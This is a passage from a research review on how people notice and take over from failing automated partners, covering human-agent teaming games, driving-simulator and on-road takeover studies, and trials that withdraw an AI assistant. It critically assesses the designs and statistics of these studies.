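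Each player had a four-minute session alone and then one with each of four agents. One agent aimed fairly well throughout. The others aimed equally well most of the time, but each failed twice per session, for 30 seconds at a time. One stopped moving and showed no sign of activity, which the researchers called a lapse. Another made mistakes of priority, swinging back and forth between targets without reaching any. The last made slips, aiming so badly that it hardly hit anything. In simulations, the three faulty agents did not differ significantly in how many missiles they hit, so differences in how people coped should come mainly from how each agent failed.

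Of the three agents' failures, the lapse is the closest to a stop, and it was silent. The other two agents produced wrong output. The lapsed agent started working again in the next level, but missiles kept coming in the meantime, so waiting for it was harmful.

To measure reliance, the researchers recorded how long players steered the crosshair themselves. More time spent correcting or replacing the agent meant less reliance on it. Daronnat reports these averages:

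| Partner | Missiles hit | Steering by the player (seconds) | Rating of "I can trust the agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 24.9 | – |
| Steady agent | 89% | 10.4 | 64 |
| Agent that stops | 87% | 13.2 | 44 |
| Agent that wavers between targets | 85% | 15.3 | 45 |
| Agent that aims badly | 86% | 13.4 | 47 |

Steering time is a total, so it does not show how soon players reacted to a stop, but it does allow a rough estimate of whether they took over at all. The agent was inactive for a quarter of the session. If players had ignored the stops, they would have steered for 10.4 seconds, as they did with the steady agent. If they had steered as much as they did alone during the inactive quarter, and as much as they did with the steady agent for the rest, they would have steered for 0.25 × 24.9 + 0.75 × 10.4 = 14.0 seconds. The actual figure was 13.2 seconds, about three quarters of the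 way from the first estimate to the second. This suggests that players did most of the aiming while the agent was inactive, assuming that the game needed steering at an even rate.

The stops did not visibly harm performance. On a score that combines missiles hit with economy of shots, players did slightly better with the agent that stopped (0.73) than with the steady agent (0.71). The difference only just reached significance (p = 0.048) and was one of several comparisons, so it may be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that players were more economical than the agent, since a slightly higher share of their shots hit when they played alone.

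The conditions strongly favoured a takeover. The tutorial included a stop by the agent to teach players that they might have to take control. They had just practised the game alone, they were already looking at the crosshair, and a motionless crosshair among moving missiles is easy to notice. The experiment therefore shows that people can and will take over when they expect a stop, notice it and know how to do the job. It provides little evidence about how they respond to a first stop that is hard to notice.

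Players took over successfully from the agent that stopped, but they trusted it no more than the other faulty agents and gave it the highest average rating for deceptiveness. Trust ratings are a poor substitute for watching what people do, though many studies of human-agent teams rely on them. In an earlier experiment with 30 players, Daronnat found that trust and steering time were strongly correlated (−0.80), but in the experiment with stops the correlation was only −0.25.

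In the earlier experiment, players also did worse with a bad partner than with none. Two of the agents aimed poorly all the time. Players with these agents steered about as much as they did alone, but hit only 58% to 60% of the missiles, compared with 64% alone. Daronnat concludes that in most circumstances an agent that contributes nothing is better than one that is indecisive or inaccurate, which fits Bainbridge's view that automatic systems should fail obviously.

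In the experiment Correia, Guerra and colleagues report in *Exploring the Impact of Fault Justification in Human-Robot Trust* (2018), the agent suddenly stopped working during a collaborative game, according to Daronnat. They found that justifying the fault softened its effect when the consequences were less severe. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal had 54 people do a physical task with a robot that failed repeatedly, to test whether identical failures affect people differently from varied ones. Both teams were mainly interested in how people judge the robot. Experiments that halt an agent, leave the person free to wait, and time the wait seem to be scarce, although some are easy to miss because researchers use so many words for a stop (lapse, omission, fault, breakdown).

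### A pilot that nobody can replace

People can take over from a failing partner only if they have access to the controls. *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) describes an Arizona State University study of teams in which nobody could do the failing partner's job. A navigator and a photographer worked with a pilot to fly a simulated drone past a series of targets and photograph them. The experimenters told the participants that the pilot was an AI system, but it was a trained researcher in another room, following a script so that the failures came on schedule. The three could communicate only by text chat. Twenty-two pairs took part, each flying ten 40-minute missions over two days.

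From the second mission on, each mission usually included two failures. In some failures, part of the photographer's or the pilot's display went blank and a teammate had to supply the missing readings. In others, the pilot misunderstood information about a target or flew on before the photographer had taken the picture. In the last mission, a staged cyber-attack made the pilot head for enemy territory, and the team had to alert an intelligence contact.

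The pilot kept flying in all of these cases, so none was a complete stop. The teams' only remedy was to correct the pilot by repeating the target information or telling it to turn back. Similarly, people who use AI agents can often prompt the agent again before they do the work themselves. Correcting a partner takes different skills from taking over its work, since a navigator who can't fly the drone may still be good at telling the pilot what it got wrong.

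The 19 teams that Lematta analysed overcame an average of about 1.4 failures per mission. So even after hours of practice with a small set of failures, teams left more than a quarter of them unresolved. The high-performing teams overcame 1.80 per mission, the middle group 1.43 and the low-performing teams 1.15. The gap is partly an artefact, because the researchers used this score, among others, to sort the teams.

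While the pilot was failing, high-performing teams volunteered information in the chat about 2.0 times a minute, compared with 1.5 times in low-performing teams. They also asked slightly more questions. High-performing teams wrote more when the pilot failed, which was usually the harder problem, than when a display failed, while low-performing teams wrote at much the same rate in both cases. The groups did not differ in the total number of messages they sent. Volunteering information may have helped teams recover, or the better teams may have noticed the pilot's failures sooner and so had more to write about.

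Lematta also tested whether good teams experiment more with how they communicate, by counting messages that fell outside the routine for each target and had new content or a new combination of sender and recipient. High-performing teams averaged 46 of these messages, middle teams 22 and low-performing teams 36, so variety alone did not make a team good. Teams also sent about 43 such messages in the first mission, before anything had failed, so some of the variety evidently came from people learning the job.

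### Answering a robot's call for help

When an agent gets stuck and asks for help, whether the person responds promptly may depend on how the agent has behaved before. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (2023), from Delft University of Technology, describes a computer game in which 54 people moved boxes out of a house together with a simulated robot. Either partner alone could carry a light box at normal speed or a medium box at a thirtieth of that speed, but a heavy box needed both of them. When the robot needed a second carrier, it called for help.

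Everyone played twice, and for half of the participants the robot was programmed to work badly in the second game. It broke eight boxes, delivered four to the wrong place and went for three out of order. Average trust in this group fell from 4.1 to 1.4 on a five-point scale, while in the other group it stayed at about 4. Their average time to answer the robot's calls doubled from 15 to 30 seconds. In the other group it fell from 12 to 7.5 seconds, presumably because people had got better at the game.

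Response times varied enormously, and the researchers classed the effect as small (p = 0.04). They found no significant change in how often people called the robot for help or in the proportion of boxes the two carried together. So most people did not abandon the partnership, but many changed their plans. After working with the faulty robot, five times as many people as before said they first delivered the boxes they could carry alone, while in the other group the number only doubled.

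The researchers interpret the slower responses as a decline in the person's trustworthiness as a teammate. A less critical interpretation is that people saw little point in hurrying to help a robot that drops boxes. Either way, the result matters for systems that ask people to take over. Experiencing failures can make people better at noticing the next one, as the first-failure effect suggests, but in this game it also made them slower to respond when the robot asked for help. However, the robot only asked people to help carry a box, and it never stopped working altogether. People might respond differently if nothing would get done without them.

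### Does having a partner weaken the urge to act?

Bystanders in an emergency sometimes do nothing because each assumes that somebody else will call for help. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Something similar could happen when people work with a machine. If they feel less responsible for the outcome, they might be slower to step in when the machine stops.

Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, tested part of this idea in two online experiments. A circle grew on the screen, and participants had to press a key to stop it before it turned red. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but if the circle turned red they lost the maximum. They played sometimes alone and sometimes with "Bobby", a smiling face that the experimenters introduced as an artificial partner that could also stop the circle. After each round, participants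 rated how much control they had felt over the outcome, from 1 to 100.

People felt less in control with Bobby, even in rounds that they had ended themselves. In the first experiment, which had 123 participants after exclusions, the average rating was 63 with Bobby and 69 alone. In the second, which had 102, it was 62 with Bobby and 72 alone. Le and colleagues also added a condition to the second experiment in which Bobby watched but could not act. This made no significant difference to how much control people felt, so the effect depended on the partner being able to act and not just on its presence.

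An indirect measure of agency moved in the opposite direction. When people deliberately cause something, the time between their action and its effect tends to seem shorter than it was. Psychologists call this temporal binding, and many treat stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Participants reproduced the interval by holding down a key. In the first experiment, they held it for 91% of the true interval with Bobby and 98% alone, and in the second, for 84% and 89%. Le and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflect a conscious judgement about responsibility, while binding reflects how strongly people link an action to its effect.

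The evidence that ratings fell is much stronger than the evidence that binding rose. The statistical evidence for stronger binding was, by the usual convention, on the border between inconclusive and moderate. Researchers also disagree about whether binding measures agency, because it occurs even when one event causes another without anybody intending it.

Participants stopped the circle themselves in 68% of rounds with Bobby, compared with 82% alone, and the second experiment gave similar figures. Diffusion of responsibility could explain the difference, but so could the design of the experiments. The experimenters had programmed Bobby to act in 30% of rounds, and whenever Bobby acted first, the participant could not. Participants would therefore have acted less often with Bobby even if they were just as willing to act. The experiments show that a partner reduces the feeling of control,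 but they do not establish that it makes people hold back.

How much control people feel also depends on how much the machine does. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) asked 60 people, in two experiments, to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar with a joystick. A computer removed a fixed share of their error without their knowledge. At 90% automation, for example, a cursor that would have been ten centimetres off target appeared only one centimetre off. People felt more in control with a third of the error removed than with no help. Their ratings between 66% and 90% did not differ significantly from those with no help, and fell below them only at 95% and 100%.

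Ueda and colleagues suggest that leaving operators a small contribution may be enough to preserve their sense of agency. They doubt that the 90% figure would hold for other tasks, and an earlier flight-simulator experiment they describe supports that doubt. As Berberian and colleagues automated more steps of a manoeuvre to avoid a collision, people's sense of agency weakened. The joystick task also kept people moving constantly, because the cursor vanished if they paused for more than a second. People who only watch, or who press a button now and then, may lose the feeling of control at much lower levels of automation.

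Players who felt in control were not necessarily ready to take over, because their own steering had become worse than they knew. In the published examples of their movements, their hands strayed further from the target as the computer's share grew. If the computer had stopped helping at 90%, the cursor would have shown ten times the error that the player had been seeing.

Ueda and colleagues mention a weak sense of agency as one proposed cause of poor performance after automation fails. Neither they nor Le and colleagues tested this, because no partner in their experiments failed. To support the explanation, an experiment would have to show that people who feel less in control before a stop are slower or less likely to take over after it. Without that evidence, the fall in ratings gives reason to suspect a problem but doesn't show how large it is.

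### Looking without seeing

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) looked for social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. They measured both how well people worked beside a machine and how they felt about it. Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot arm called Panda had apparently already marked the defects. The pictures were blurred except in a small window that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board people inspected and for how long.

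Panda's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session. In the last quarter, Panda left five defects unmarked. Students working with the robot found an average of 3.30 of these five (66%), while students working alone found 4.23 of the same five (85%).

The students with the robot appeared to work as hard as the others. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board, took about the same time and reported similar effort and responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a supervisor who checked only that operators inspected every board, or recorded where and for how long they looked, would overestimate how well they were checking.

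The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.06, which makes the result less certain. An earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, in which people filled gift bags alone or with a partner, found no loss of output when the partner was a robot.

Social loafing is also not the only possible explanation. The students working alone had spent three blocks finding 72 defects without help, while the others had seen all 72 already marked. The students who saw the marks therefore had less practice at spotting defects, and after 240 boards without an unmarked defect, they had little reason to expect one. Either factor could reduce detection without any loss of motivation, even if the marks came from ordinary software. Separating these explanations would require a group that saw the same marks but did not believe a teammate had made them.

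Expectations about the partner do seem to matter among human inspectors. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* summarises research that found no loafing beside a moderately reliable partner and found that a weak partner could even lead people to work harder. If the same holds for machines, people will be least attentive beside the best ones. However, Panda's misses were wrong outputs, and the robot kept marking other boards. If it had stopped, all its marks would have disappeared at once, which should be much easier to notice than one missing mark among many correct ones.

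### When people interrupt a web agent

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided when the partner would fail. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) instead recorded when people chose to step in during ordinary web tasks. At Carnegie Mellon University, 20 participants each completed 20 tasks with an AI agent that operated a web browser. Ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami within a budget, were the same for everyone, and each participant chose the other ten.

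*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that suggests and carries out one step at a time. The user can pause it, reject a step, take a different one and then hand control back. In case studies on five websites, people and the agent together completed 95% of tasks, with people doing only 15.2% of the steps. A few human actions at the right moment can evidently get a task done that the agent would not have finished alone.

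Participants in the later study gave several reasons for stepping in. Some corrected wrong actions or clarified a preference they had not thought to mention, such as a brand of toothpaste. Others helped with parts of a page that the agent handled badly, including drop-down menus and the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. People also intervened when the agent got stuck repeating invalid or redundant actions, and did a few steps by hand to get the task moving again. A looping agent, like a stopped one, makes no progress on the task, but the activity on the screen may make the problem harder to recognise.

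Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how often, how much and when they intervened, and whether they gave control back. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened. "Takeover" users intervened seldom and late, then tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and kept swapping control with the agent. "Collaborative" users made short, early corrections and consistently handed the task back.

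So a takeover can be temporary, and people differ in whether they replace a struggling agent or get it going again. The four groups should be read as describing only these 20 people, because the researchers set the sorting program to find four groups, and with so few participants some must be very small. The agent also needed help regularly, so users got practice at intervening that they would not get with an agent that seldom failed.

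Predicting when somebody would step in was difficult. The best model that Guo and colleagues trained was correct on 85.3% of steps, the same as a rule that always predicts no intervention. The trained model identified some of the interventions, which the rule never can, but its timing was poor.

Guo and colleagues left the hands-off group out of this exercise because it had no interventions to predict. Its members may have had little to correct, or they may have accepted poor results or failed to notice that the agent was in trouble. A count of interventions does not distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers also did not stage any halts that would have forced hands-off users to choose between waiting and doing the task themselves.

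## Driving simulator studies

Researchers who stage a failure in a driving simulator know to a fraction of a second when it began. The simulator also records the steering wheel, the pedals and the car's position many times a second. The first movement of the wheel or brake shows whether and when the driver took over, and the car's path afterwards shows how well. Most other experiments separate these three outcomes less clearly.

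Studies usually measure how quickly drivers respond by their takeover time. This runs from the request to take over, or from the critical event on the road if there is no request, to the driver's first intervention. It includes the time spent noticing, understanding and deciding, but does not show which took longest.

Drivers have to notice different things depending on the type of system. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes the levels of automation defined by the engineering body SAE International. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must always watch the road and step in without being asked. A Level 3 system does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must respond when the system asks them to take over. Level 3 therefore relies on the car to announce failures. But the car can only request help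 with a problem it has detected, so a Level 3 system can also fail silently.

### When the car requests a takeover

Most experiments have studied failures that come with a warning. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all done in simulators, with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

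Much of this range comes from how long drivers had to take over. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. In comparisons of long and short time budgets, drivers given the long one took 1.35 seconds longer on average. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between drivers' ability to take over quickly and their motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare may take over slowly out of care, checking the mirrors and adjusting the seat first.

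Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to drivers' response time. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a request with sound or vibration than to a purely visual one, although only a handful of studies made that comparison. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers were also one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, consistent with the first-failure effect. Because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition, many of the averages used to calculate the overall mean include people who had just practised.

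The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, since they have no takeover time. If nine drivers respond after 2.5 seconds and a tenth hits the obstacle without responding, the average is still 2.5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn against using their results to decide how much time drivers need to take over safely.

The 2.72-second figure is an average over experiments with very different deadlines, and about half of all drivers may need longer. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* wrongly describes it as what is generally considered the minimum a driver needs to regain control safely. The same paper also reports tests of two production vehicles in situations that their lane-keeping systems could not handle. The takeover requests came only about half a second before the cars left their lanes. That is less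 than the fastest average takeover time in the meta-analysis, so in practice these failures were almost silent.

### Steering failures without a warning

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied what drivers do when automation fails without a takeover request. They graded each failure by its time to lane departure, which is how long the car would take to leave its lane if the driver did nothing. This is more informative than response time alone, because a two-second response leaves ample time to correct the car if it would leave its lane in ten seconds, but comes too late if it would leave in one.

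Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds took part, and the researchers excluded one who kept moving the wheel while the automation was on. The others each completed 192 trials of 15 seconds. The car drove itself around a bend at 8 metres a second (29 km/h) on a road three metres wide. At some point the computer added a constant error to the car's turning rate, and the car began to drift. The driver had to pull a paddle behind the steering wheel to disengage the automation, then steer back.

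In most trials, the automation kept steering, but incorrectly. In the most severe failure, the car stopped turning and went straight, as it would if automated steering shut off in a bend. It would have left the road in 2.23 seconds. The researchers repeated four failures, the gentlest of which allowed 9.55 seconds, and mixed in 24 others so that participants could not learn a few fixed patterns.

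Drivers responded later to gentler failures, but not so much later that they used up all the extra time. When they had no other task, the average time remaining at takeover was 0.33 seconds plus 0.36 times the time to lane departure. Subtracting this from the time to lane departure gives the average response time:

response time = 0.64 × time to lane departure − 0.33 seconds

For example, a car travelling at 108 km/h covers 30 metres a second. If drivers responded as they did in the experiment, the distances would be as follows:

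| Time to lane departure | Average response time | Distance covered before the response | Distance left before lane departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 s | 1.10 s | 33 m | 34 m |
| 4.68 s | 2.67 s | 80 m | 60 m |
| 7.12 s | 4.23 s | 127 m | 87 m |
| 9.55 s | 5.78 s | 173 m | 113 m |

A driver who takes nearly six seconds to respond to a gentle drift has more room left before leaving the lane than one who responds to a sharp failure in 1.1 seconds. In the sharp failure, waiting one more second would leave the driver only about four metres, or 0.13 seconds, before leaving the lane. This example assumes that drivers respond the same way to the same time to lane departure at almost four times the speed tested. The experiment did not check this.

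In half of the trials, drivers also listened to a stream of letters and counted certain ones. The task left their eyes free, and they could press the response buttons without letting go of the wheel, so any effect had to come mainly from the mental effort. The task reduced the average margin at takeover by about 0.1 seconds, or three metres in the example. It also made drivers' first steering movement about 12% smaller than it was without the task at the same margin. Someone who responds late ought to steer harder, so the two effects compound each other.

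Drivers left the road in only nine trials of the experiment, or 0.25%. Mole and colleagues used their statistical model to simulate many more drivers, and counted a takeover as unsafe if less than half a second remained before lane departure. For failures with two seconds to lane departure, 1.3% of simulated takeovers were unsafe without the letter task and 4.4% with it. The task delayed takeovers by an average of a tenth of a second, but more than tripled the risk because accidents come from the slowest responses. As with the air traffic students, most of the variation was within the same person from one failure to the next.

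Mole and colleagues call these figures a lower bound because their participants saw no traffic, had little else to look at and knew that failures would come. To allow for surprise, the researchers added one second to every response time, based on the difference between first and later takeovers in the meta-analysis. With this delay, more than 75% of failures on their example motorway and country-road bends ended with the car outside the lane. The one-second estimate came mostly from drivers responding to takeover requests, often with plenty of time, and may not apply to a driver who is already watching the bend. The 75% figure is better read as showing how little delay these situations allow than as a forecast of how often cars would leave the road.

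### Silent and announced faults compared

In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) compared a silent fault with an announced one. Volunteers did a word search on paper while a simulated Level 3 car drove them along a motorway. During one drive, the turn signals failed to appear on the car's displays as it overtook another vehicle. During another, a ransomware message filled the central touchscreen, with the driver's name and a demand for £200 in Bitcoin. A third drive had no fault. Of the 38 people recruited, 37 finished, but software problems left driving data for only 32 after the silent fault and 33 after the ransomware.

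Six drivers (19%) took over after the silent fault and nine (27%) after the ransomware. The difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a large effect. If the two sets of drivers are treated as separate samples, the results are compatible with a takeover rate between 12 percentage points lower and 29 points higher after the ransomware.

In both cases the car kept steering itself, overtook safely and issued no takeover request, so most drivers who carried on with the word search made no mistake. One driver who took over after seeing the ransomware crashed about four seconds later. In this experiment, unlike on Flight 401, taking over was more dangerous than leaving the automation alone.

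Only one of the six drivers who took over after the silent fault reported noticing the missing signals. The others may have sensed a problem they could not identify, or may have disliked the overtaking manoeuvre, although nobody took over during the same manoeuvre in the fault-free drive. Payre and colleagues conclude that drivers may not resume control after a connectivity fault but will after an automation fault. The second claim goes beyond their evidence because the automation never failed.

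Fewer drivers went back to the word search after the ransomware than after the silent fault (24 compared with 32), so an announcement can make people more watchful even if it does not make them take the wheel. But a ransom demand shows a problem with the screen, and the driver has to guess whether the steering is affected too.

The meta-analysis is a better source for how much an announcement speeds up takeover. In experiments that directly compared takeovers with and without a request, the request shortened takeover time by 0.58 seconds, about 17 metres at 108 km/h. Averages across different experiments show the opposite, 2.75 seconds with a request and 2.40 without, but this is probably misleading because the experiments without requests differed in other ways. For example, they more often used Level 2 systems, whose drivers were supposed to be watching. Even the 0.58 seconds may understate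 the value of an announcement, because the average excludes drivers who missed a silent failure altogether.

### Drivers who look but do not act

Many cars check that drivers' hands are on the wheel or their eyes are on the road, to keep them ready to take over. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether that is enough in three experiments with 106 drivers, on a test track instead of in a simulator. After 30 minutes of highly reliable automated driving, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

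The researchers attribute the crashes to drivers' expectations. The drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they needed to act, presumably because the car had driven well for half an hour and they expected it to handle the obstacle too. In the circuit-board experiment, by contrast, students looked at defects but apparently did not register them. The situation also differs from one in which the automation stops, because the car was still driving itself, and a driver who sees an object ahead cannot tell from that whether the car has detected it. The 28% figure calls for some caution because it combines the stationary car with the garbage bag, and a driver might reasonably decide that hitting a bag is safer than swerving.

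Checking a driver's hands and eyes can therefore show that the driver is in a position to take over, but not that they will. Wen and colleagues suggest that people who feel little agency over a Level 2 car may treat it as a Level 3 car and wait for a request to take over. The track experiments are consistent with this idea but did not test it.

Recent simulator work shows that the problem persists with attentive drivers and more elaborate displays. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, exposed 48 drivers to six situations in which a Level 2 car failed to detect a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 events the researchers summarized, about 15%. The odds of a takeover were roughly 15 times lower at night than by day, and 9 times higher for hazards in plain view than for hidden ones. These estimates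 are imprecise, but both effects were evidently large.

Some of the drivers had a display that drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, so a missing box could reveal something the car had failed to detect. Others saw the car's planned path, and a third group saw both. The boxes improved drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness. Displaying the path increased trust, which may not be desirable when the car is about to hit someone. The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, although the researchers report an indirect benefit through awareness.

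The definition of success was also generous. The simulator paused as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than ten degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way, then skipped the rest of the event, so a driver who swerved into oncoming traffic would have counted as successful. The 85% success rate therefore measures whether drivers started to intervene, and is no evidence that they would have avoided the collision.

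These late reactions count against automation only if people driving by hand react sooner. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared the two groups. Drivers of the hands-off cars made their first relevant manoeuvre later and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard had fully developed, for instance by slowing down early. A supervising driver who waits to see whether the car will slow down loses some of that time, even if they spotted the hazard just as quickly.

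### What volunteers know in advance

Participants in simulator studies often know far more about the coming failure than a driver on the road would. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people steer past slower traffic with help from automation. In all eight automated trials, the car silently headed for a collision with a motorcycle, and the driver had to intervene to prevent it. The researchers had warned participants that the system might cause collisions and that they would need to step in.

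The study was sensibly designed to find out how people experience shared control. It compared steering together with the automation and temporarily taking over from it, and participants complained when the wheel resisted their input. But, as with the laboratory experiments in which automation failed repeatedly, we can infer little from the results about a driver who has had no trouble with the automation for a year.

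Mole and colleagues' participants faced some kind of steering error in every trial, and Wang and colleagues gave theirs a practice failure before the six test failures. The test-track study was closer to ordinary driving because the conflict came after 30 minutes without problems. This may help explain why so many alert drivers crashed. Half an hour is still very short compared with the months an owner spends learning what a car can do. Longer use could make people more complacent, but it could also teach them where the system tends to fail.

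Crashing in a simulator is also harmless, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a low sense of risk could discourage a fast response. Real danger could therefore make drivers respond faster on the road than in a simulator, while surprise would make them slower. These two errors may not cancel out. Differences between conditions, such as the delay from holding a phone, are likely to carry over to real roads better than exact response times.

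### Takeovers on real roads

Recordings from ordinary driving avoid both problems, but researchers can't control what happens in them. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. They reviewed video and vehicle data to remove takeovers in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206.

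In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. The typical takeover on the road therefore differs from the one in most experiments, because the driver disliked what the car was doing, or expected to, and intervened while it was still driving. Takeover time is usually measured from a request to take over, so it can't be measured that way in these cases. The remaining third can include drivers who cancelled the system with a button and then braked, as well as cars that stopped driving by themselves.

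Drivers who acted first were not immediately safe. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. They calculated the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

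A response time measured to the first touch of the brake would miss this period, when the driver has taken over but the danger is still growing. Some of the decline occurs simply because two cars that are getting closer keep doing so until braking takes effect. The figures do not show that these drivers braked worse than people who had been driving by hand. The data include only takeovers, so they cannot be used to determine how often a driver should have intervened and didn't.

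*Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American owners of cars with driver assistance, 12 of them Tesla drivers. Some found it predictable when the car handed back control. One said her car had only ever disengaged when it lacked the input it needed. Others found the handoffs frightening. One driver complained that the car "dumps me out of autopilot whenever things get slightly confusing", and another described it switching off in heavy traffic on a six-lane highway. A third said that on country roads the car would hand back control at a sharp bend if it could not see around the corner.

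These accounts describe real cases of the automation stopping, and they suggest that it stops disproportionately often when driving is difficult. Such stops would be harder to handle than failures an experimenter has timed for convenience. But the drivers were relying on memory, and a frightening handoff on a bend is more memorable than a dull one on a straight road. The sample was also only sixteen volunteers, recruited largely online and at charging stations, so it cannot show how common either kind of handoff is.

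Even attentive drivers reported that the automation had shut off. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a Tesla user described resting a hand on the wheel when the car indicated that no hand was there and disabled the system. Another user chose to stop using the automation for about a month after the car wrongly braked hard on an interstate in perfect weather.

Some handoffs were accidental. One of Perry and Ammari's drivers said most of his were, because he tapped the brake by reflex when entering a corner, which switched the system off. He also had to keep some pressure on the steering wheel to show he was there, but if he flinched and gripped it, the car gave him control he didn't want. Some of the takeovers in Wang and Zhou's recordings may also have been accidental, since pedal data alone cannot show whether a driver acted by reflex or decided to intervene.

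## Randomised trials that take AI help away

A driver whose car hands back control already knows how to drive, but people often use AI chatbots for work they are still learning. When the chatbot stops working, they may lack both the skill to continue and an up-to-date picture of the task. Several research teams have tested this by giving some people an AI assistant, taking it away, and comparing their unaided work with that of people who never had one. The researchers choose who gets the assistant at random, so the groups should start out alike and the researchers can attribute a later difference to the assistant.

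In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether people take over the task at all. They ran three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, who could skip any problem.

### Fractions with and without help

In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, from simple ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 to calculations with three steps. For the first 12 problems, one group had a sidebar assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5 model. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems unaided.

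The AI group solved 57% of these three problems and the control group 74%, a difference of about half a problem per person. The AI group also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%, or roughly one extra skip for every four people.

However, the two groups were no longer alike by the time Liu and colleagues compared them. The researchers had excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. Controls had to solve these problems themselves, while people in the AI group could copy the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 controls (26%) but only 6 of the 191 people with AI (3%), so people who were bad at fractions were mostly dropped from the control group but kept in the AI group.

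If none of the excluded people could have solved a single test problem, including them would lower the averages to about 55% in the AI group and 54% in the control group, and the gap would vanish. That assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that the first experiment deserves little weight on its own.

Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first did three easy problems by hand, before learning which group they were in. The researchers excluded only those who got all three wrong or failed an attention check, which removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. This time the controls also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the three easy problems and was removed when the AI group lost the assistant.

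The gap in solving shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the test problems and the controls 77% (p = 0.019). That is about one problem fewer for every five or six people. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the gap was similar, at 78% for the AI group and 85% for the controls. The AI group skipped 10% of the test problems and the controls 7%, not a significant difference. The true effect of AI help on skipping could plausibly be anywhere from a slight decrease to an increase of about six percentage points. The better experiment therefore supports a small loss of performance, but it does not confirm that people give up more often.

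### Answers, hints or neither

Liu and colleagues suggest that the overall result for skipping hides differences in how people used the assistant. At the end of the second experiment, they asked the AI group about this:

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved before | Solved after | Skipped after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
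| Not used | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

"Before" refers to the three easy problems. The figures are calculated from the averages and changes Liu and colleagues report, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

The people who asked for answers did worst afterwards and skipped the most problems. This does not show that asking for answers caused this, because assistants were assigned at random but people chose how to use them. Someone who wants to finish quickly will tend to ask for answers and also to skip problems later. Liu and colleagues point out that the groups did not differ significantly on the easy problems, and they acknowledge that the comparison is not necessarily causal.

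People who had the assistant but never used it solved 89% of the test problems, while the controls solved 77%. Both groups worked by hand throughout, so the assistant can hardly have caused the difference. Most of it presumably comes from the kind of person who chooses not to use an assistant. The gap between the controls and the people who asked for answers is just as large. Differences between people could account for much of that gap too, so the results on the easy problems are weak evidence of the assistant's effect.

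### Reading

The third experiment replaced fractions with reading comprehension. The 201 participants read pairs of short texts and chose the best of four answers to a question about them. They did one problem unaided, five with or without the assistant, depending on their group, and three more after it was removed. The controls lost a sidebar of test-taking tips at the same point.

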